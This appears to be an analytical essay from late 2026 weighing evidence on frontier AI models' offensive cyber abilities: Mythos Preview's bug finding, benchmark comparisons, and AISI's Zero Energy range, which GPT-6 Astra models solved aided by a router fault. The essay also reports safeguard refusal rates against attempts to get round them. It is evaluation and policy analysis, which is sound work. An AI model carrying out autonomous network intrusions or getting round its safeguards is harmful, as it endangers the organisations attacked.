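AISLE's prompt asked the models to consider how the code's comparisons behave when these numbers wrap around. This pointed them towards the overflow, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester's review of the dispute. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the same function without that hint and ran each eight times. Only four of the 40 answers mentioned the overflow, and in one of those the model still concluded that the code was safe.

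Semgrep also gave the models the whole file, which is closer to what Anthropic had done. In 80 runs across the two bugs, no model gave a completely correct account of either. The models named the right function as the main problem in only three runs. Opus 4.6 mentioned the FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but each time it blamed something else first.

Semgrep's test doesn't prove that only Mythos Preview could have found these bugs. A model with a 10% chance of finding a bug on each run would miss it in all eight runs 43% of the time. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview. Anthropic spread its thousand runs over many files, so those runs don't give a success rate for the right file.

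False alarms are another problem for AISLE's argument. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flagged just 1% of the functions would produce about 100 false reports, making the real flaw hard to find.

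Fort acknowledged that his experiments didn't show small models finding and exploiting the bugs on their own. He argued that a good surrounding system can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so the model itself matters less. According to the penetration tester's review, AISLE later used this approach with a cheap model to rediscover the FreeBSD bug, but did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one. The evidence supports AISLE's view that cheap models can do part of the work, but it does little to show whether Mythos Preview finds more bugs than other models when none of them are told where to look.

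### The scan of curl

The scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a better test of discovery because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone else with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

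Stenberg's team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities, as low severity. It judged three others to be false positives and the last to be an ordinary bug, though Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, hardly any of them false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the tools curl had used before, and he called the excitement around it "primarily marketing".

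Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. A better model would find little if the easy flaws had been fixed and few others remained. Epoch AI interprets the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find.

But in the comments on the penetration tester's review, Fort wrote that AISLE scanned curl after the curl team had fixed Mythos Preview's finding and discovered six more vulnerabilities, all of which received official identifiers. If the scans were similar in effort, AISLE's system did better than Mythos Preview on this program. The penetration tester replied that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos Preview had one chance. Fort answered that AISLE's later scan was also a single pass. Neither gave the cost of the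 two scans, and the comparison was between a specialised system and a model that someone else had set up.

The curl result is therefore evidence against the strongest claims about discovery, but it comes from one program, and Firefox gave the opposite result. Anthropic reported that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. That ratio compares the two models fairly only if Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

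How well a model finds flaws also varies by type of flaw. The bugs Anthropic showcased were mostly memory errors, which its researchers knew well and could check automatically. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested a web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of 144 known cases (13.9%) and ranked 15th of 17 set-ups, while Opus 4.7 found 23.5%.

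Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded those answers by a different method. The supporting software can matter more than the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three set-ups as with the worst, and with one of them it did worse than Mythos. The low ranking therefore doesn't show that Mythos is weak at this task, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain on memory errors carries over to every other kind of flaw.

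### Why the vulnerability counts rose

Epoch AI also looked at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of their published vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. A chart of these numbers shows a spike when Mythos Preview appears.

Spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic offered participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in model credits, which would pay for 5,000 searches at the price of the OpenBSD one. OpenAI was funding a similar programme, Daybreak.

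If the organisations spent the same as before, a count 3.6 times as high would mean they found 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities per dollar, but if they tripled their spending, it would mean only 20% more per dollar. The counts are consistent with either case, and also with an older model run on a much larger budget.

Some of the rise over the 2025 baseline would have happened without Mythos Preview, because AI tools were already finding more vulnerabilities before April, as the fixes to curl show. A fairer baseline would project that earlier growth forward. Some organisations also used several models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. However, the counts would also miss some flaws found in April and May because of publication delays, which would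 understate the rise.

Better models may also be one reason for the extra spending. A large search is worth paying for only if people can check the results, and checking was the bottleneck here. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects by 22 May, but outside firms had reviewed only 1,900. They judged 90.8% of those to be real. The reviewed cases probably weren't a random sample, so the rate for the other 21,119 could be much lower.

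The model's severity ratings also call for caution. Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But among 27 vulnerabilities that later received official identifiers, the final rating matched the model's in only 13. Of the eight that Mythos Preview rated critical, one kept that rating. The contractors and the maintainers may have disagreed because severity depends on how people use the software. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, a requirement that is hard to see from the code. XBOW also found that the model tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

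An experiment could separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending. The organisers would randomly assign similar programs to Mythos Preview or an older model, give both models the same budget, and have reviewers check the findings without knowing which model produced them. They could then compare how many real vulnerabilities each model found per dollar and how many false reports it made.

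### Whole attacks and the comparison with GPT-5.5

Besides AISI's ranges, the main evidence on whole attacks is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private set of attack scenarios. Its environments include security monitoring and simulated employees whom the attacker may try to deceive. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies are comparable.

| Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|
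| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Muse Spark | 0% |

Mythos Preview scored 12.6 percentage points above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released later, but the uncertainty is large. Irregular's results for GPT-5.5 covered 11 challenges. If Anthropic's results covered the same 11, and success rates vary between them as much as in the earlier cyber range example, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, even before allowing for luck on individual attempts. The gap is therefore slightly less than two standard errors. The 3-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

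Another common objection is based on that near-tie. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI found the two at a similar level. Sceptics asked how large the leap could have been if a rival could match Mythos Preview so soon.

Mythos Preview may still be a sudden jump in capability even though GPT-5.5 performs at the same level. On AISI's expert exercises, both models scored at least 16 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, according to figures in Digital Watch. GPT-5.5 also did much better than GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench. These results, and AISI's finding that both models beat its earlier trends, are consistent with a jump at both companies.

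The objection does refute the idea that Mythos Preview was far ahead of all other models at carrying out whole attacks. It also weakens one argument for restricting access, since a publicly available model had about the same ability, although OpenAI's safeguards limited what ordinary users could do with it. However, that model matched an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and a newer checkpoint did better on AISI's ranges.

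In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) went further than AISI's results allow. He based the comparison in his title on AISI's evaluations, which include exercises in vulnerability research but didn't measure how well the models find unknown flaws in real software. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control through about half of the bugs, and GPT-5.5 was far behind.

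### The objection from general progress

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, responded to excitement about METR's time horizons for software tasks. He wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index measures general ability, so Mythos could be near the trend there and still have improved greatly at hacking.

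Marcus's remark is relevant to a different claim by Anthropic. The abstract of its *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, not just cyber ones. Outside estimates put the model only about one or two months ahead of the trend in general ability, compared with about seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. Marcus was therefore largely right about general ability as those estimates measure it, but his remark is the wrong evidence to use against the cyber claim.

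Marcus also complained that METR's headline figure requires a model to succeed only half the time. That is a serious weakness for a company that wants an AI system to work unsupervised. But an attacker who can retry an exploit on a private copy of the software needs much less reliability, because one working exploit is enough.

### What the evidence supports for each ability

"Leap" is a fair description of Mythos Preview's improvement at writing exploits. The model beat Opus 4.6 by a factor of ten or more on ExploitGym and in the Firefox test, on problems from several programs. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes this as the model's biggest advance, though Semgrep has been sceptical of other claims. The main reservations are that Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and that many of them removed defences a real attacker would face. Neither seems likely to explain such a large gap between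 two models tested under the same conditions.

The evidence suggests that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities, but doesn't yet support calling it a leap. It seems to find perhaps twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of runs, does especially well when it can read source code, and probably wastes less of reviewers' time on false alarms. Older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, and a cheaper model in the right system can sometimes match or beat Mythos Preview. Nobody has published a comparison on a fixed budget, so we can't tell from the surge in published vulnerabilities how much better it is.

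AISI's phrase "a step up" is about right for whole attacks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did clearly better than the models just before them, but there was no convincing gap between GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview checkpoint. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was probably stronger than either, though the evidence is mostly ten attempts at each of two weakly defended networks.

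## Judging the Zero Energy result of December 2026

The other major claim of 2026 is based on Zero Energy, a cyber range that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved, according to AISI's report of 1 December. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted AISI as calling the rate of progress since April "striking". This evidence also comes from a single simulated network, but the results are far more one-sided than those for Mythos Preview. A fault in the range's router also changed what the test measured.

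### The network and the objective

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines belong to three Active Directory forests: corporate, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what on a company network. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an administrator in one forest doesn't automatically have power in another.

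The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that tries to block malicious activity). The model starts on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details. According to Help Net Security, it must recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash itself. Checking whether the model recovered the hash is as simple as grading a capture-the-flag task.

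AISI told the models only the objective. Unlike in The Last Ones, it hadn't planted a route for them to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the hash, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which took this detail from another site's summary. So until a model succeeded, nobody knew whether the range could be solved.

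The Astra models approached the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses about the hardened services and designing experiments to test them. They also built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. But those ranges had deliberately planted attack routes, so models had less need to do research on them. The records of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July that failed at Zero Energy, would help to separate the two explanations. If Sol also ran experiments but got nowhere, the range prompted the behaviour and the Astra models were better at it.

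### The results

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Runs cut short | 0 | 1 | Not reported in the press |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 74% to 100% | 72% to 100% | Depends on the number of attempts |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Engadget reported that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a version from shortly before the model's release, according to Diario TI.

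According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If that run counts as a failure, the model's score is 11 of 12 and the lower end of its Clopper-Pearson interval falls from 72% to 62%. Leaving the run out is reasonable, because the model didn't cause the interruption. However, slow runs are more likely to be interrupted, so testers who regularly drop interrupted runs will tend to drop the slow, difficult ones and make a model look better than it is. Here only one run in twelve was interrupted, so the effect is small.

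The completion counts can't show which Astra model is better, because both reached the maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 40% as much, which suggests a real improvement. But its runs varied a lot (the fastest took about a third of the median time), so a proper comparison needs the time of every run.

### Chance, budget and a single range

Press accounts don't give the number of attempts GPT-5.6 Sol had, but it hardly matters to the question of chance. If Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.011 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12, and 0.033 against GPT-6 Astra even with the interrupted run counted as a failure. With ten failures, the p-value against GPT-6.2 Astra would be below one in 100,000. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between Sol and the Astra models, though it could explain the gap between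 the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones.

The number of attempts matters when estimating the size of the gap. Two failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 84%, and twelve failures with a rate of up to 26%.

The token budget is harder to dismiss. If GPT-6 Astra cost the same per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, its median run used about 187 million tokens, almost twice the 100 million that AISI allowed on its ranges in the spring. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran under the old limit, the limit might have caused some of its failures. A reader would need to know the budget for all three models to rule this out.

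Even with equal budgets, the result would cover only one range. If we count networks instead of attempts, AISI has one success in one, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Results for other ranges would help a great deal, and AISI has built several since April.

Other tests show how much the choice of network can matter. *Synthetic APTs (2026)* describes an earlier evaluation in which a single AI attacker was tested on two ranges with no defender. The attacker compromised a simulated technology company in one session. On a military scenario with two critical infrastructure organisations, it needed several sessions, most of which ended in only partial compromise.

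It would also help to know whether the 23 successful Astra runs all took the same route. If they did, the network may have had one weakness that both models could recognise every time, and closing it might reduce the success rate to zero. If they took several routes, the result reflects the models' abilities more and a particular mistake in the network's design less.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* went beyond the evidence when it described the Astra models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, and directly compare the Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI expects to test other companies' models later. The current results don't show whether Mythos Preview, or one of Anthropic's later models, would have solved Zero Energy too.

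### The router fault

AISI had intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems and take over outward-facing machines to reach the internal network. But a misconfigured router let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside, so it could reach internal services and domain controllers (the servers that hold a domain's accounts and passwords) directly from its starting machine. According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the fault.

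AISI acknowledged that the models had started from what security testers call "assumed compromise". Companies often commission such tests because intruders regularly get past the outer defences with a stolen password or a deceptive email. The models still had a lot to do, since they had no login details, but the test no longer covered the initial break-in. A model that got past the external machines in only half of its attempts would complete the whole attack at most half the time, however reliably it did the rest.

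Engadget's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as having broken in on its first try is therefore misleading. AISI's narrower claim, that the models compromised a more secure network without human help, is better supported. So is its statement that it hadn't deliberately placed the attack paths the models found, although it had created one opening, the router fault, by accident. The NCSC's failure to find a complete route in the design is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the fault was in the network AISI actually ran.

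The comparison between models depends on whether all three ran with the same fault. Mathur wrote that the fault put both Astra models further inside than intended, but did not mention GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has said that future versions of the range will correct the problem, which suggests that it had no corrected version when it ran these tests. So all three models most likely had the extra access, in which case the comparison stands. If GPT-5.6 Sol had run without the fault, it would have faced a harder task and the gap would mean much less.

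A shared fault might not have helped the models equally. If a model had to discover on its own that it could fake internal connections, the Astra models may have noticed this while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it. The comparison would still be fair, since noticing such things is part of hacking, but the result could depend largely on one accidental weakness. Knowing where GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts stopped would settle this. If it reached the domain controllers and got no further, the fault doesn't explain its failures.

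The next version of Zero Energy should resolve most of these questions. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

### Why Irregular's results look less alarming

In September 2026, three months before AISI's report, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. But the same model, or at least one with the same name, solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

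The two organisations tested different things. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges include attacks on real products. In those attacks, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. To break into one well-protected product, an attacker needs a flaw in that product and a way around every defence surrounding it. On a network, an attacker can combine smaller weaknesses in how machines trust each other, and can try another machine if an attack on one fails. AISI noted that the Astra models combined what they learned across systems.

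"Hardened" also means different things in the two tests. Zero Energy had strong protections compared with AISI's earlier ranges, but AISI had switched some Windows defences off, and the models had more access than intended. The models might have failed on a network where every protection worked. The two findings are therefore compatible, because GPT-6 Astra might be able to take over a well-protected network with a few gaps but not a target with no gaps.

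On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. Sol's score was so close to the maximum that this test couldn't have shown a gap as wide as the one on Zero Energy. On evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra therefore seems to be much better than Sol at working out how to attack a network but hardly any better at staying hidden while it does so. Zero Energy didn't test evasion, because it had no security team to hide from.

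The distinction matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's finding is evidence against the first. The Zero Energy result is evidence for the second, but only if a simulated network with some protections missing counts as hardened. cursdeguvernare.ro reports that the behaviour AISI saw supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

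### Why the range fell sooner than AISI expected

AISI had forecast that the range would outlast the models of 2026, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". But models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

Part of the reason may be the five months it took to build the range. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task models can complete would slightly more than double in that time. A designer who aims just beyond the best current model may therefore end up with a range the next model can already solve. This could easily have happened here, since AISI began its series of harder ranges after April and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

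The router fault also made the range easier than the one AISI had in mind for its forecast, so the forecast might have been correct for the intended version. That seems doubtful, since the Astra models never failed a completed run and so could probably have handled a somewhat harder range, but only a test on the corrected range can show whether the forecast was right.

The designers may also have misjudged what is difficult for a model. Human experts look for routes they know from experience and have limited patience for long experiments that may lead nowhere. A model can work on an obscure protocol detail for 15 or 40 hours for a few hundred dollars. This persistence may matter most on a network with no obvious way in, where a human reviewer would expect an attacker to give up.

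AISI's surprise shows that its sense of difficulty was a poor guide to how long the range would go unsolved, but it doesn't show how difficult Zero Energy is. AISI could estimate how long a human expert would need for The Last Ones. Zero Energy had no known route through it, so there was no human solution to time, and the result can't be placed on a time-horizon chart. AISI could judge the difficulty better by giving skilled human teams the same starting access and several weeks, and by running older models with large budgets.

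The surprise is also weak evidence for AISI's remark, quoted by The Jakarta Post, that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% with a July model to 100% with a September one. Steady progress could produce the same jump if the range's difficulty lay between the two models' abilities. The range is also saturated now, so it can't show whether progress slows down.

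### Attacks on real networks

Most of the early cautions about the result came from AISI and the NCSC themselves. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called it a significant step up, but warned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Some of the test's conditions made it easier than a real attack, while others made it harder.

AISI tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards off. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can rephrase and try again, so the chance of stopping a determined person may be much lower than 91.5%. Safeguards also offer no protection once someone steals a model or releases one with similar abilities for anyone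 to download.

Some Windows protections were also off because they didn't work properly on AISI's virtual machines. One was Credential Guard, which makes it harder to copy password hashes from a computer's memory. The models had to steal a password hash, but Credential Guard doesn't protect the database on a domain controller where Windows stores a domain's hashes. It would have made a difference only if the models had stolen other credentials from memory along the way.

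The systems also lacked security updates from September onwards. Penligent's account of OpenAI's ExploitBench check suggests that GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before the summer, so it probably didn't include descriptions of the flaws those updates fixed. The model could still have found some of them on its own.

The network was small and kept everything on the company's own premises. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins, and AISI acknowledged that a network without them is unusual. The result doesn't show how the models would handle the different targets in a cloud-based company. Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that build up in most companies. Users and old systems usually make an attacker's work easier, and Haigh noted that the range may be more secure than many live networks. The models had no internet access, so they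 couldn't look anything up or download tools.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important difference. Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system responded to its warnings. The table shows how often the attack would finish if defenders had a constant chance of catching and stopping the intruder each hour.

| Length of attack | 5% chance of being stopped per hour | 20% chance per hour |
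|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 76% | 31% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 45% | 3% |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 11% | Under 0.1% |

The hourly chances are made up, and a real attacker could slow down to attract less attention. But they show that the speed difference between the two Astra models, which didn't affect their scores, could matter a lot against a team that responds, and why 12 of 12 can't be read as a success rate against a defended company.

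*AgentCyberRange*, whose tests predate the Astra models, found that AI attackers left warning signals when they faced defences. Haigh likewise expects attacks of this kind to be detectable, but that helps only if defenders react in time, and some don't. In August, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported that human hackers from the US cyber defence agency CISA gained control of a domain at both organisations they attacked in tests. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. A simulation without defenders may be fairly realistic for organisations like the one that didn't.

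Real attacks with AI help can also move much faster than the Zero Energy runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* describes an intrusion at an internet provider, which Microsoft reported on the same day as AISI's results. The attackers were searching customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, though they may have prepared for much longer before anyone noticed them. They mostly used familiar techniques and left many traces. Microsoft concluded that an AI tool helped with parts of the operation, but the evidence didn't show that the tool acted entirely on its own.

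AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. That is a fair description of the models' ability, but the completion rate could be lower in attacks on real companies, where the models might face defenders, full Windows protections and a network perimeter they have to breach first.

Haigh's own estimate is more limited. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks without human help. The estimate is plausible, but it rests mainly on the poor security that the NCSC often sees. A model wouldn't need to solve Zero Energy to take over a network as weak as The Last Ones.

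He also expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, they would catch up between January and March. In AISI's July tests, however, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, and a similar lag would put the date in April.
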